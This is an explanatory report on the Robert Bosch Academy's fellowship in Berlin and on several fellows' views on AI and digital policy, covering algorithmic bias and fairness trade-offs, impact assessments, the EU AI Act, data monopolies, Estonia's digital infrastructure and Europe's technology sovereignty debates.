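# The Robert Bosch Academy and its fellows on technology and AI policy

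## How the Robert Bosch Academy and its fellowship work

The Robert Bosch Academy in Berlin invites people from politics, research, culture, business and civil society to spend several months there working on their own projects. The Robert Bosch Stiftung, a German foundation, set up the Academy in 2014, funds it and houses it in the foundation's Berlin office. The Academy's main programme is the Richard von Weizsäcker Fellowship, named after a former German president who sat on the Stiftung's board of trustees for many years. Its fellows have included a former president of Costa Rica, a South African playwright, several former foreign ministers and many scholars and journalists. A few work on artificial intelligence (AI), digital policy or technology's role in rivalry between states.

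The Academy was founded on 20 June 2014, according to Lohse-Friedrich's *10 years of the Robert Bosch Academy* (2024), an anniversary article on the Stiftung's website. The Academy denies being a think tank, though it can look like one from outside. Its online account of itself, *Space to Think. Reason to Act*, says it has "neither a policy agenda, nor research goals", and it focuses on the reflection that comes before either. It enters into no formal partnerships. Fellows speak only for themselves, and their views need not match the Stiftung's. The Academy therefore has no published position on AI, and readers can consult only what individual fellows have said and written.

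A fellowship can have no agenda and still aim to affect policy. The Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Richard von Weizsäcker Fellowship* lists among the benefits that German decision-makers gain new perspectives from the fellows, while the fellows gain contacts and a view of how German and European policy is made. Henry Alt-Haaker, who then headed the Academy, went further in the Robert Bosch Academy's 2021 factsheet, *Think.Debate.Inspire*, where he expected fellows to "offer solutions to common problems". The website now opens more modestly, with a question about which question to ask next, but the Academy still wants its fellows to meet much the same people.

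### From nomination to lifelong membership

People cannot apply for the fellowship. According to the Academy's *Richard von Weizsäcker Fellowship*, candidates are suggested by its own networks, partners, former fellows and advisory contacts in various regions and professions. The Academy looks for professional standing, international experience, curiosity and a readiness to take other people's views seriously. It also tries to form a group with a mix of regions, disciplines and life histories. It is less clear who makes the final decision. In *Professor J.P. Singh Appointed to German Fellowship—for a Second Time* (2021), George Mason University said the Academy's board had chosen Singh, its professor of international commerce and policy, but the Academy's own description of the selection mentions no board or jury.

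Fellows arrive with a question, a book or a research plan, which they may change during their stay. Residencies typically last three to ten months. Cathy Mulligan, a specialist in the digital economy, stayed from January to June 2024, according to her Academy profile. The philosopher Omri Boehm has a ten-month residency, from October 2026 to July 2027.

Most of the fellowship consists of conversation. Staff work with each fellow to plan an individual programme of meetings with people in politics, universities, business, culture and civil society, in Berlin and elsewhere in Europe. They also help fellows refine their projects and organise workshops. The Academy offers weekly lunches, talks in the library, study trips and an optional German course. To help with the move, it provides only a letter for the visa application and introductions to agencies that find flats.

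Lectures and essays are a small part of what a fellow does in Berlin. In 2021 the Robert Bosch Academy reported about 1,000 background meetings and some 25 public events a year, with up to nine fellows in residence in any one month. If all nine places were full throughout the year, each fellow had roughly nine background meetings a month.

Fellows also give public lectures and join expert discussions. When they go home they remain members of the network, and the Academy invites them back every year.

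The programme has grown steadily. By around the end of 2018 it had brought "sixty-plus" fellows from about 30 countries to Berlin, according to the Robert Bosch Stiftung's *How Do We Want to Live with A.I.?* (2019), an interview with Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI's social effects. The total was 90 fellows from 36 nations in 2021 and more than 100 from 46 nations in June 2024. The Academy's undated German factsheet, *Think.Debate.Inspire*, lists 127 fellows from 50 nations, and by August 2026 the Academy counted 139 from 50 countries.

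Over the same period, the stated maximum rose from 18 fellows a year in 2024 to 25 now. Actual intake has been lower, with fewer than 39 new fellows joining between June 2024 and August 2026, or fewer than 18 a year. Some residencies also go to former fellows, who aren't included in that count.

### Lectures, the Forum and the podcast

The Academy has two regular public series, the Academy Lectures and "AVoid: Missing Questions for a Just Future". It publishes some lectures in full, including former Canadian senator Ratna Omidvar's June 2026 lecture on diversity and social cohesion. By July 2026 its online collection, *Contributions, projects, and publications by our Fellows*, held 222 items. These essays and lectures are the best evidence of what a fellow thinks, because they appear under the fellow's own name.

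The Richard von Weizsäcker Forum, which began in 2015, brings together fellows from all years and outside guests each autumn. In 2025, about 70 fellows met in Berlin and Frankfurt from 6 to 10 October, and the programme included a separate strand on technology. They discussed the rapid construction of data centres and other AI infrastructure, the energy and raw materials it consumes, and digital sovereignty, meaning the ability of a state or region to control the digital technology it depends on. A visit to Frankfurt Airport covered the resilience of critical infrastructure and the limits of technical control over it.

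The Robert Bosch Academy's *Richard von Weizsäcker Forum 2025* records questions without giving answers. It asks, for instance, how innovation can continue without further damage to the planet, and what governments, companies and civil society owe one another when some of them depend heavily on the rest. The report is good evidence that AI infrastructure was a topic at the Academy's main gathering, but it does not attribute any view on AI to a named speaker.

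The theme of the meeting in Berlin from 5 to 8 October 2026 was partnerships and alliances. The registration page, the Robert Bosch Academy's *Richard von Weizsäcker Forum 2026* (2026), lists no technology session, but it was written before the event, so there may still have been one.

The podcast has changed more than the Forum. Until 2026 it was called *Think. Debate. Inspire* and presented one fellow a month on a global problem. It is now called *The Next Question*. Pradnya Bivalkar, a senior project manager at the Academy, has hosted it since January 2023, at times with colleagues. In each of the first two episodes under the new name, a fellow talks with a historian, and neither episode is about technology. The older series came closer to that subject. Mulligan appeared twice, Matthew Rascoff of Stanford's digital education office talked about AI in classrooms, and Natalia Gavrilița,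 a former prime minister of Moldova, talked about disinformation in elections.

### Technology among the fellows' subjects

The German factsheet lists "science and technology" among thirteen topics, which also include migration, health, climate finance and the media. It was not one of the three key topics of 2021, which were international relations, social change, and peace and human rights. When it turned five, however, the Robert Bosch Academy (2019) already counted the social effects of digitalisation and AI among its recent themes.

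The topic labels are also only a rough guide. The Robert Bosch Academy listed Anasuya Sengupta, who campaigns for the knowledge of marginalised communities online, under science and technology as well as education, while a fellow who studies censorship might just as easily be listed under media. In late November 2026 the Academy had six fellows in residence, and its home page showed a guiding question for each. None of the questions was about AI. The closest was from Marija Golubeva, a former Latvian interior minister, who asks how open societies can defend themselves against Russian sabotage and disinformation.

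| Fellow | Time at the Academy | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Kate Crawford | from 2018; May–September 2023 | AI, bias and power |
| J.P. Singh | 2019; appointed again in March 2021 | AI and German competitiveness |
| Anasuya Sengupta | September–December 2023 | Whose knowledge appears online |
| Cathy Mulligan | January–June 2024 | Digital economy and its regulation |
| Matthew Rascoff | podcast guest in 2025 | AI in education |
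| King-wa Fu | before June 2024 | Media and information control |
| Natalia Gavrilița | podcast guest in early 2025 | Disinformation and elections |
| Marija Golubeva | before June 2024; July–December 2026 | Sabotage and disinformation |
| Ivan Krastev | fellow by 2021 | Europe and rivalry between states |

The Stiftung described Crawford as a fellow since 2018, but her profile, the Robert Bosch Academy's *Kate Crawford* (2023), lists only a residency from May to September 2023. She probably came twice, since the 2021 factsheet already includes her among the fellows.

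The table draws on profiles, factsheets, essays and podcast notes, and covers only nine of 139 fellows. Others have very likely touched on technology in work that the Academy files under another heading. Parag Khanna, whom the 2021 factsheet lists without dates or a project, is a borderline case because he writes on geopolitics, supply chains and migration, and treats technology mostly as infrastructure.

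None of the nine fellows works on technical AI safety, which is research on how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend and how to test whether they do. Crawford comes closest, because she demands that AI systems be tested before release. The others treat AI as a matter of law, economics, education, media or power, as one would expect from a programme that recruits public figures and policy scholars.

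Singh (2021) dealt most directly with German industry. In *Germany Can Handle Crises*, an essay for the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, he argued that the country's problem was slow adoption. Small and medium-sized firms provide 60 percent of employment in Germany, he wrote, but only 6 percent of them had put an AI strategy into practice. He thought that the government's flagship project, Gaia-X, addressed the wrong worry. Gaia-X was a plan for a European platform on which firms could store data without relying on American or Chinese providers, and Peter Altmaier, then economics minister, had championed it. The executives and academics Singh interviewed were afraid of hacking and of losing engineering secrets, and storing data elsewhere would not solve either problem.

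He also blamed unclear laws. Developers could not tell, for example, which rules applied to data flows in simulations or in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward. He wanted clearer data laws, incentives for firms to use machine learning, and support for regional clusters, not large projects from Berlin or Brussels. His model was Cyber Valley in Baden-Württemberg, a network founded in 2016 that links universities and public research institutes with companies, including Amazon and Google.

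Singh's diagnosis of Gaia-X is the stronger half of the essay because it draws on what people in the affected firms told him, although he does not say how many he asked. His case for clusters gives examples of successful companies but does not compare them with firms outside a cluster. His reasoning also has a gap, since a firm may care little where its data is stored while the state has good reason to care, because a foreign supplier or government could cut off many firms at once. His interviews cannot settle whether the state should be concerned, and digital sovereignty was under discussion again at the Forum four years later.

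### The closed door

Grzegorz Nocko, the Academy's director, defends confidentiality as a condition of thinking well. In the Academy's German factsheet, he describes a place that slows people down and lets them think in confidence, tolerate contradiction and ask new questions. He has a point, since an official who expects to read a remark in the newspaper will tend to repeat the official line, and a visiting fellow learns little from that. Discretion also matters for some fellows' safety. Tecla Wanjala, a Kenyan human rights advocate, told the Academy that in Berlin she could walk around without looking over her shoulder.

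Selecting fellows by invitation is practical because former ministers rarely apply for fellowships. An institution that wants a mixed group can also assemble one more easily by inviting people than by choosing among applicants.

Outsiders cannot judge how fellows are selected or how much influence they have. Former fellows help to nominate new ones and may well favor people like themselves, but nobody outside can check this without figures on who was considered and rejected. The background meetings are equally hard to check. If a fellow with firm views on AI regulation meets a dozen members of the Bundestag, the German parliament, the public has an interest in knowing, even if the fellow represents no one else.

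Fellows describe their access to policymakers as considerable. Singh gave a presentation to members of the Bundestag in 2019 and told George Mason University that the Academy "provides great access to the top echelons of German policy making". The playwright Mike van Graan spoke similarly to Lohse-Friedrich about reaching the highest decision-makers. But access is not the same as influence, and both men were speaking in publications with an interest in the programme's reputation.

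Fellows mostly report effects on themselves. James Kondo changed careers. Sonja Licht, from Serbia, came to understand German society better through meetings with parliamentarians and ministries. Obiageli Ezekwesili, a former Nigerian education minister, had the most tangible result. At the Academy she worked out a plan for reforming politics, which she then turned into a school for future leaders in Nigeria. No fellow in these accounts mentions a German law or decision that changed as a result of their fellowship.

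In their descriptions of the fellowship, the Academy and the Stiftung include no independent evaluation that could test such accounts, and they state no budget or stipend. The few details about money concern the Forum. For 2026, the Academy committed to paying for flights and hotel, and asked fellows on intercontinental routes to consider premium economy instead of business class.

The Academy could publish more without breaching confidentiality, which protects what people say in meetings. It could disclose how many people it considers each year, who chooses among them and which ministries or parliamentary groups its fellows visit. It already does something similar for the Forum. The 2025 report ends with the names of more than thirty outside contributors, including the Bundestag member Konstantin von Notz and Isabel Schnabel of the European Central Bank, and quotes none of them.

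In 2019, Roberto Bertollini, a fellow who had spent 25 years at the World Health Organization, suggested another remedy. He wanted the Academy to publish an annual white paper in which fellows from different fields examined one problem and set out action points for decision-makers. Outsiders could then have compared the paper with later policy. The Academy's current description of the fellowship doesn't mention such a paper, and publishing one would be awkward for an institution that says it has no policy agenda.

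## Kate Crawford and Anasuya Sengupta on AI, bias and power

In October 2018, Kate Crawford argued to the Academy that no technical fix would quickly remove algorithmic bias (Robert Bosch Academy, *Bias in AI*, 2018). Algorithmic bias is a systematic disadvantage that a computer system's decisions impose on a group of people. Crawford was then co-director of the AI Now Institute, a New York University centre for research on AI's social effects, and a principal researcher at Microsoft.

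In the interview, Crawford also mentions her time in Germany as a fellow, which confirms that she stayed at the Academy twice. Her first stay had begun by October 2018, and her second was her 2023 residency.

### Why Crawford distrusts the quick fix

Crawford's argument starts with the data from which machine-learning systems learn patterns that they apply to new cases. If employers, police forces or courts treated one group worse in the past, their records contain that treatment, and the system learns it as if it were a fact about the group. Her examples included Google advertising that did not show women highly paid jobs, American software that rated black prisoners as more likely to reoffend, and policing software that led to over-policing of poor communities. Policing software can make its own errors worse, because officers record more crime where they patrol more, and developers then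 train the next version on those records.

Crawford saw companies and researchers trying to fix bias quickly with a mathematical formula for fairness that engineers could build into a system. She expected this to fail because the inequality is far older than the software. She had already said on a Microsoft Research podcast in February 2018 that bias had no quick technical fix.

She also worried about how people could resist. Discrimination has always existed, she said, but people could rise up against an unjust system when they could see it. Someone rejected by an algorithm may not know that one was involved, and even if they do, they can rarely find out how it produced the result. In health care, she said, people had lost their treatment because a system classified them as no longer needing it, without human involvement. Employers could track emails, meetings and breaks, sometimes through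 laptop cameras, which gave them still more power over their staff.

Crawford concluded that nobody should use a tool if nobody can guarantee that it will not discriminate. Yet she had just said that such systems would always discriminate in some way and that society would have to decide where to accept this. Taken literally, the two statements rule out every such system, including the ones she was prepared to accept. She took a more workable position in her interview with the Robert Bosch Stiftung, where she asked for a way to appeal against unfair decisions, trials before release, and regulation of the most invasive tools, such as facial recognition. In some areas, such as criminal justice, she thought it might be best to avoid AI until it worked better.

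Even this version lacks a comparison with people. When a court stops using a risk score, a judge still has to decide whom to release, and judges have biases that are also hard to see. A fairer test is whether the tool treats people worse than officials do without it. The tool could prove better or worse. One faulty score can do damage in every court that buys it, but an auditor can test software on ten thousand cases, which isn't possible with a judge.

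### A worked example of the fairness problem

Suppose a court uses a score to flag people who are likely to reoffend. Groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and 500 people in group A and 200 in group B will reoffend. The score flags 80 percent of the reoffenders in each group. Its precision, the share of flagged people who reoffend, is also 80 percent in both groups, so the score looks even-handed so far.

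In group A, the score flags 500 people. It is right about 400 of them, or 80 percent, and misses another 100 people who will reoffend. The 100 people it flags wrongly are 20 percent of the 500 in group A who will not reoffend. In group B, the score flags 200 people and is right about 160. The 40 it flags wrongly are only 5 percent of the 800 in group B who will not reoffend, so people who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

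The general relation, with *p* as the share of a group that reoffends, is:

share wrongly flagged = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × share of reoffenders caught

If precision and the share caught are the same in both groups, only the first factor differs. It is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, and adjusting the software doesn't change either value.

Something similar happened with COMPAS, an American risk score that Crawford probably had in mind. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.85 percent of black defendants and 23.45 percent of white defendants had received a high-risk score.

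Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a general result of this kind in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They used calibration instead of precision, so that, for example, about 30 percent of the people given a 30 percent risk should reoffend in each group. They also required that reoffenders get the same average score in both groups, and that non-reoffenders do too. No method can meet all three conditions unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the score predicts perfectly. Even coming close to all three requires data that come close to one of those cases.

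A designer can still satisfy two criteria out of three, as a simulation in mathbabe's *Two out of three “fairness” criteria can be satisfied* (2017), a blog post, illustrates. For the court in the example, the choice looks like this:

| Option | Precision (A / B) | Reoffenders caught (A / B) | Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the score as it is | 80% / 80% | 80% / 80% | 20% / 5% |
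| Make the score worse for group B | 80% / 50% | 80% / 80% | 20% / 20% |
| Act on a random quarter of the flags in group A | 80% / 80% | 20% / 80% | 5% / 5% |

Making the score worse for group B wrongly flags another 120 people there and helps nobody in group A. Ignoring three-quarters of the flags in group A spares 75 harmless people and misses 300 more reoffenders. The court can't use mathematics to decide which of these is fair, and to that extent Crawford is right. She made the same point about image search, where someone has to decide how many men and women should appear under "doctor". She called such questions political and objected to technology companies settling them in private.

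Technical work can still be useful despite the theorem. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) concludes that trade-offs are unavoidable, both between kinds of fairness and between fairness and accuracy, but how severe they are depends on how good the score is. If better data raised precision and the share caught to 95 percent in both groups, the score would wrongly flag 5 percent of harmless people in group A and 1.25 percent in group B. The ratio would still be four to one, but the number of people wrongly flagged would fall from 140 to 35. The best reply to Crawford is that engineers can still spare most of the people a score harms, even if they can't make it fair by every definition.

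The example favors the engineers in one respect, since it assumes that the court knows who reoffended. Real records usually show arrests or convictions instead. If police watch group A more closely, part of the gap between 50 and 20 percent comes from policing, and a score can match the records very accurately while repeating the error. Crawford's argument about history is strongest here, and a fairness formula that treats the records as true can't correct that error.

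### Impact assessments and the EU AI Act

Crawford offered a procedure as well as a criticism. She and three co-authors set it out in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), which the AI Now Institute published in April 2018. An algorithmic impact assessment is a review of an automated decision system's likely effects, used to decide whether and how a public body should use the system. They modeled it on the environmental impact statements that American federal agencies prepare before major projects.

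The process begins before an agency commits itself to a system, while the public and elected officials can still object. The agency makes four disclosures in a fixed order:

1. It publishes its definition of an "automated decision system".
2. It describes each system's purpose, reach, rules of use and timetable.
3. It assesses the system for inaccuracy, bias and harm to the communities affected, and works out how to deal with the problems.
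4. It proposes a plan for giving outside researchers access once the system is running.

The public then comments on the assessment. People can bring a challenge through a due process procedure if they think the assessment is inadequate or object to a harmful use that the agency has failed to correct. The agency later renews the assessment, because a system's effects can change while it is in use.

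The authors wanted the rules to cover every system, however an agency acquired it. A rule that applied only to purchases would not have covered the platform that Palantir, a data analysis company, gave the New Orleans police free of charge. Because the platform was free, the arrangement was less visible to the city council. The mayor's office did not renew the contract after journalists revealed it.

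The procedure's weak point is that the agency writes the first assessment of a system it already wants. Outside researchers are supposed to correct for this, but they need money and access, and vendors can invoke trade secrecy. Reisman and colleagues discuss both problems and do not present the procedure as a complete solution. Governments may also adopt only the easy part. Canada requires its agencies to complete a checklist version, according to *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, and a checklist gives the public much less opportunity to object than open comments and a right of challenge do.

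The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, meets some of Crawford's demands, including much of what she wanted on facial recognition. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only to look for certain victims and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. They also need a basis in national law and, except in urgent cases, advance approval from a court or an independent authority. The Act also bans building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras. These bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Police may still run recorded footage through facial recognition, which the Act classes as "high-risk", meaning it is lawful under strict conditions.

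The Act's impact assessment is less demanding than AI Now's. Before public bodies first use most kinds of high-risk system, they must assess the risks to fundamental rights, describe who is likely to be affected and plan human oversight. They report the result to a regulator but need not invite public comment or let outside researchers examine the system. The Act's rules on explanation are closer to what Crawford wanted. People significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the organisation responsible to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

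Under the original timetable, the duty to assess and the right to an explanation were both to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as policing and welfare. This would delay both the duty and the right, but not the Act's bans. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, already entitles people in the EU to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions with serious effects. It also requires organisations to assess risky data processing, although, as Reisman and colleagues pointed out, they do not have to publish those assessments.

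In her Academy interview, Crawford said Germany had a "great opportunity" to debate accountable AI, which the United States was not yet doing to the same extent. The AI Act supports her view of Europe's direction, though nothing connects her fellowship to any of its provisions.

### From biased scores to empires

Crawford's later work focuses more on what AI consumes than on single decisions. Her book *Atlas of AI* (2021) challenged the idea that AI exists mainly in "the cloud" and described the minerals, energy, supply chains and human labour behind it, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Prof. Kate Crawford*. In *Eating the Future*, Crawford (2025) compared generative AI to a metabolism that takes in text and images, uses electricity and water, and produces "slop", masses of synthetic content, some of which ends up in the training data of later models.

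The essay is strongest when it describes particular places. In South Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI built a data centre that reached the limit of the local grid, so the company installed methane generators that emit nitrogen dioxide and formaldehyde. The people nearby are mostly black and already have high rates of asthma. This continues the argument from 2018, since one group again suffers the harms of a system that others control.

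Her general forecasts are weaker. She writes that a generative AI query uses at least ten times as much power as a web search, but gives no source. She also expects models trained on their own output to decline into nonsense. The studies she cites found this decline when that output made up too much of the training data, but developers can filter the data and mix in human work, and models have kept improving since she wrote.

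In August 2026 Crawford returned to Berlin for a month to work on a new book as a guest of the Weizenbaum Institute (2026), which studies digitalisation and society. According to the institute's *Mapping Empires* (2026), she argued in a public lecture on 20 August that AI redraws historical patterns more than it breaks with them. Crawford traces the routes of imperial power since 1500 and finds echoes of colonialism, militarisation and automation in today's systems. In her view, the most advanced models have become strategic assets and instruments of statecraft as well as products. She had given a talk of the same title, *Mapping Empires* (2025), in November 2025 for the Long Now Foundation's series on long-term thinking. Her second Berlin lecture, announced for 22 August in C/O Berlin's *The Metabolic Logic of AI Slop* (2026), took up the argument of her essay.

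The comparison with empire helps to show who supplies the minerals and labour and who collects the profit, but it is much less useful to an official with a decision to make. A city could have followed the 2018 procedure step by step, whereas the 2025 essay calls for cooperative ownership and different energy systems without explaining how to achieve them. A resemblance across five centuries also doesn't establish that the causes are the same. Crawford still gives practical advice, though, and sits on the AI council of Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez.

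### Sengupta and the knowledge missing online

Anasuya Sengupta also connects today's technology with colonial history, but she begins with the people whose knowledge is missing from it. She co-founded and co-directs Whose Knowledge?, a feminist campaign that works in many languages to put the knowledge of marginalised communities at the centre of the internet. As an Academy fellow, she was interviewed by Krainer (2024) for *The internet reinforces injustice and prejudice*, which appeared on the Stiftung's website in February 2024. Sengupta prefers the word "minoritized" to "minority", because power structures push aside most of humanity on grounds such as gender, race, language or disability.

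She told Krainer that almost 70 percent of the world's people are online and that two-thirds of those users live in the Global South. Yet most scientific articles appear in English, and most of the languages on the internet come from Europe. She also said that almost half of all women were online, which looks like a slip, because more than 90 percent of men would then have to be online to bring the total to 70 percent. She may have meant that women make up almost half of users.

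A rough count supports her point about languages. Wikipedia has editions in more than 300 languages, and people speak about 7,000, so more than 90% have no edition. The share of people left out is much smaller, because most of the missing languages have few speakers and many of those speakers also use a larger language. But those who use a larger language have to read about the world, and often about themselves, in text that outsiders wrote.

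Sengupta calls her remedy "decolonizing the internet." She borrowed the idea from independence movements in Asia, Africa and Latin America and from the South African student protests of 2015 to 2017 against the lasting effects of apartheid in education. In practice it means changing who designs technology and who runs it. Sengupta wants power to move from a few companies, such as Google, Amazon and Meta, to networks that serve communities. She also wants designers to start with the people they usually consult last. She said that car makers tested seatbelts only on male dummies and that women suffered a 71 percent higher injury rate. Her group would go beyond inviting women to help design a better seatbelt and ask people with different kinds of expertise what safety in a car means, which might lead to something other than a seatbelt.

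More modestly, she advises individuals to follow people on social media who come from other places and speak other languages. That may widen one person's view, but it doesn't change who owns the platforms. She expects more from the EU, which she sees as a counterweight to Silicon Valley, though she did not name a law she wanted it to pass.

Her argument matters more now that people take their questions to language models. These systems learn from text, so a community that has published little contributes little to their answers. In Leibniz-HBI's *Bias in KI verstehen und verringern*, the German researcher Katharina Mosene applies the argument about historical bias to large language models as well as automated decisions. Translation solves only part of the problem. A model trained mostly on English can answer a question about Yoruba history in fluent Yoruba while repeating what English-language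 authors wrote, and better translation can't supply knowledge that nobody has written down.

Such gaps are also becoming harder to notice. Crawford observed that people who once went to Wikipedia now ask a chatbot for a summary. A chatbot's smooth answer gives no sign that anything was omitted, whereas a Wikipedia reader can see that an article is missing and write it. The people whose knowledge is left out may also be doing the work behind these systems. Sengupta pointed to badly treated workers in Nairobi and Bangalore who clean and maintain the data for systems like ChatGPT.

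Sengupta wants marginalised communities' knowledge at the centre of the internet, while Crawford's 2025 essay calls for "cultural protocols that resist algorithmic ingestion". These remedies are in tension. A community that publishes its oral history openly may be giving AI companies free training material, while one that keeps it back will probably remain missing from AI systems' answers. Sengupta would presumably let each community decide, but few communities have the necessary say over how companies collect and use data. She told Krainer that in five years she would like to see organisations led by marginalised people at the centre of the internet's design and governance, though she called this a wish.

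## Cathy Mulligan and Matthew Rascoff on putting digital technology to public use

Cathy Mulligan also objects to a few companies gathering everyone's data, but she treats it mainly as an economic problem. She is an engineer who has worked on telecommunications and blockchain, and in 2019 she sat on a UN panel on digital cooperation. She now heads cyber resilience and smart automation at RISE, a Swedish research institute.

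The first of Mulligan's two podcast episodes with the Academy, *Cathy Mulligan talks about digital technologies and challenges in regulating them*, appeared in February 2024, during her fellowship. The second, listed on the Academy's website as *Catherine Mulligan talks about what went wrong in Europe during the digital revolution*, followed in October 2025. The Academy says she discussed why the public interest needs to be central to digital policy in that episode. She explains her reasons most fully in her own writing.

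### Mulligan on why digital firms are hard to regulate

Economists usually suspect a firm of monopoly power if it can raise prices without losing many customers or if it earns unusually high profits. In *Datalism and Data Monopolies in the Era of A.I.*, Mulligan and Godsiff (2023) argue that this test works badly for companies that charge their users nothing. These companies, which they call "Datalists", compete for control of data. People who use a search engine or read on a Kindle supply data for advertising, new products and AI without being paid. One person's data is worth little, but a company that pools data from millions of people has a data set its rivals can't buy.

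The paper dates this change to about 2004, when Facebook launched and companies began to exchange data through open interfaces. As evidence, it shows that the profits of Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Apple rose after each company began collecting data on a large scale. This evidence is weak because the authors chose five successful companies and did not compare them with firms that collected data and failed. Apple also earns most of its money by selling devices. Their point about prices is still sound without the profit figures.

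EU law now addresses part of Mulligan's criticism. The Digital Markets Act, which has applied since 2023, identifies powerful platforms by their size, including whether they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It forbids them to combine personal data from different services without consent, and regulators do not have to prove an effect on prices first. Mulligan's larger complaint is that users get no share of what companies earn from their data, and the law does not change that.

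Mulligan had made that complaint in an essay for the Stiftung, *Tackling Digital Inequality Together* (2020). She wrote that policymakers were dealing with "important but small things like privacy" and missing the wider economic change. In her account, people rebuilt the old economy online, with its inequality between capital and labour, and made it fragile by relying on a few multinationals. Connecting everyone would not fix this; people also need education, electricity and work to benefit from a connection. Without these, a country mostly supplies data to monopolies elsewhere.

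Mulligan wants a new social contract covering who owns data, and a more decentralised digital economy. She thinks the obstacles are political, since some people would lose power. Her example of decentralisation is Bitcoin, which showed that people could exchange money without banks. But she concedes that it made some people rich and did little about inequality. This is a serious problem for her argument, because spreading a system over many computers does not spread its ownership. In *A vision for a digital re-enlightenment of Europe*, Mulligan and Hullin (2024) set a more conventional goal, a resilient digital architecture that responds to citizens' needs.

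### How digital public infrastructure works in Estonia

One way for a state to pursue that goal is digital public infrastructure, meaning shared digital systems on which public and private services are built. Samdub (2025), in *Digital Public Infrastructure at a Turning Point*, describes a dominant model with three parts: digital identity, payments and data exchange. Estonia has had most of this for more than twenty years. When an Estonian applies for a benefit online, the process is roughly as follows:

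1. The applicant logs in with a national ID card and a PIN. The card's chip holds a secret key that proves who they are.
2. The benefits office needs an address and an income, so its server asks the population register and the tax authority over X-Road, the data exchange system Estonia launched in 2001.
3. Each register checks that the office has permission to ask. It then sends an encrypted, signed reply, and both sides keep a record of the exchange.
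4. The applicant signs the form with a second PIN, which has the same legal force as a signature on paper.
5. The office pays by ordinary bank transfer.

X-Road has no central database. Each agency keeps its own records, and for many of these records, people can look up which officials have viewed them. For payments, Estonia relies on banks and on European systems such as TIPS, which moves money between accounts in different countries within seconds. The e-Governance Academy, an Estonian non-profit, points out that Europe has long been building shared layers like this under other names.

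Shared systems can also fail everyone at once. In 2007 a month-long cyberattack crippled Estonia's government systems. An adviser to the country's digital service told GZERO Media that the attack was a "blessing in disguise" because it made security a priority early. Ten years later, researchers found a flaw in the chips of about 750,000 ID cards, and the government suspended the cards' digital functions until holders updated them. The same design would be much harder to introduce in a large federal state such as Germany, because Estonia had only about 1.3 million people and few old computer systems to replace.

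Public ownership does not by itself give the public a say. Open Future's *Why Digital Public Infrastructures?* (2026) found the public's role missing in all three settings it studied. Estonians can check who looked at their data, which most users of commercial platforms cannot do, but this does not let them decide what the state builds.

### Four European repair projects

The EU has tried to solve parts of the same problem. Gaia-X, which J.P. Singh criticised in 2021, became an association in Brussels that writes technical rules and labels services that follow them, rather than a European rival to Amazon's cloud. It let American and Chinese cloud companies join, and the French provider Scaleway left in 2021 in protest at their influence. In 2026 Gaia-X is still a standards body. Its most useful offshoot is probably Catena-X, a network through which car makers and their suppliers have exchanged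 data since 2023.

The common European data spaces have a similar purpose but cover whole sectors, such as health, farming and energy. Organisations keep their own data and share it under common rules. The European Commission announced the plan in 2020, and progress has been slow. The health data space has the firmest legal basis, a regulation in force since March 2025, but hospitals and doctors do not have to exchange the first categories of patient data under it until March 2029.

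Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote his 2024 report on competitiveness for the Commission. He wanted the EU to invest an extra 750 to 800 billion euros a year, reduce its dependence on foreign technology and simplify its rules. A year later, a think tank's Draghi Observatory counted only 11.2 percent of his 383 recommendations as fully implemented. On 3 June 2026 the Commission presented a technology package that RUSI's *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty* describes as an answer to the report. It contains two proposed laws, one on cloud computing and AI and one on chips, and two strategies. Parliament and the member states must negotiate the laws before they take effect.

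The "28th regime" would give companies an optional European legal form alongside the 27 national ones. A start-up could then expand from Berlin to Warsaw without learning a second company law, although tax and most employment rules would stay national. The Commission proposed it in March 2026 under the name EU Inc., which would let companies register online within 48 hours. No company can use it until Parliament and the member states adopt it.

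### Too little building or too much law?

Those who say Europe's problem is that it builds too little technology can point to how much it buys abroad. *Unpacking Digital Sovereignty* (2026) cites an estimate that Europe imports more than 80 percent of its digital technologies. Three American companies held almost two-thirds of the world cloud market in 2025, according to the House of Lords Library. Friends of Europe's *Europe's AI weakness has a long history of missed opportunities* traces the problem back decades. Military contracts helped IBM and other American firms grow, while European governments spent too little and were reluctant to join common projects. The EU also expects to be short of eight million digital specialists by 2030.

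Critics of regulation have evidence too. Draghi counted around 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that the EU's data protection law drove out about a third of the apps on offer and halved the number of new ones. That is a real loss, even if nobody would miss some of those apps. But the law also applied to American developers selling in Europe, so it can't easily explain why Europeans fell behind them.

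The timing is also evidence against regulation as the main cause. Amazon opened its cloud business in 2006, twelve years before the data protection law began to apply and eighteen before the AI Act entered into force. European providers' share of their home cloud market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022, according to Synergy Research Group, a market research firm. The data protection law began to apply during that decline and may have contributed to it, but the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act came too late.

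The evidence therefore favors the first explanation, too little building. The one large exception is that Europe's rules differ from country to country, and a firm that must satisfy many national authorities grows more slowly than one with a single large market. Toomas Ilves, a former Estonian president, already blamed the lack of a common digital market in ECFR's *Can Europe catch up in the digitalisation and innovation race?* (2019). The remedy is more European law, such as the 28th regime, in place of 27 national versions.

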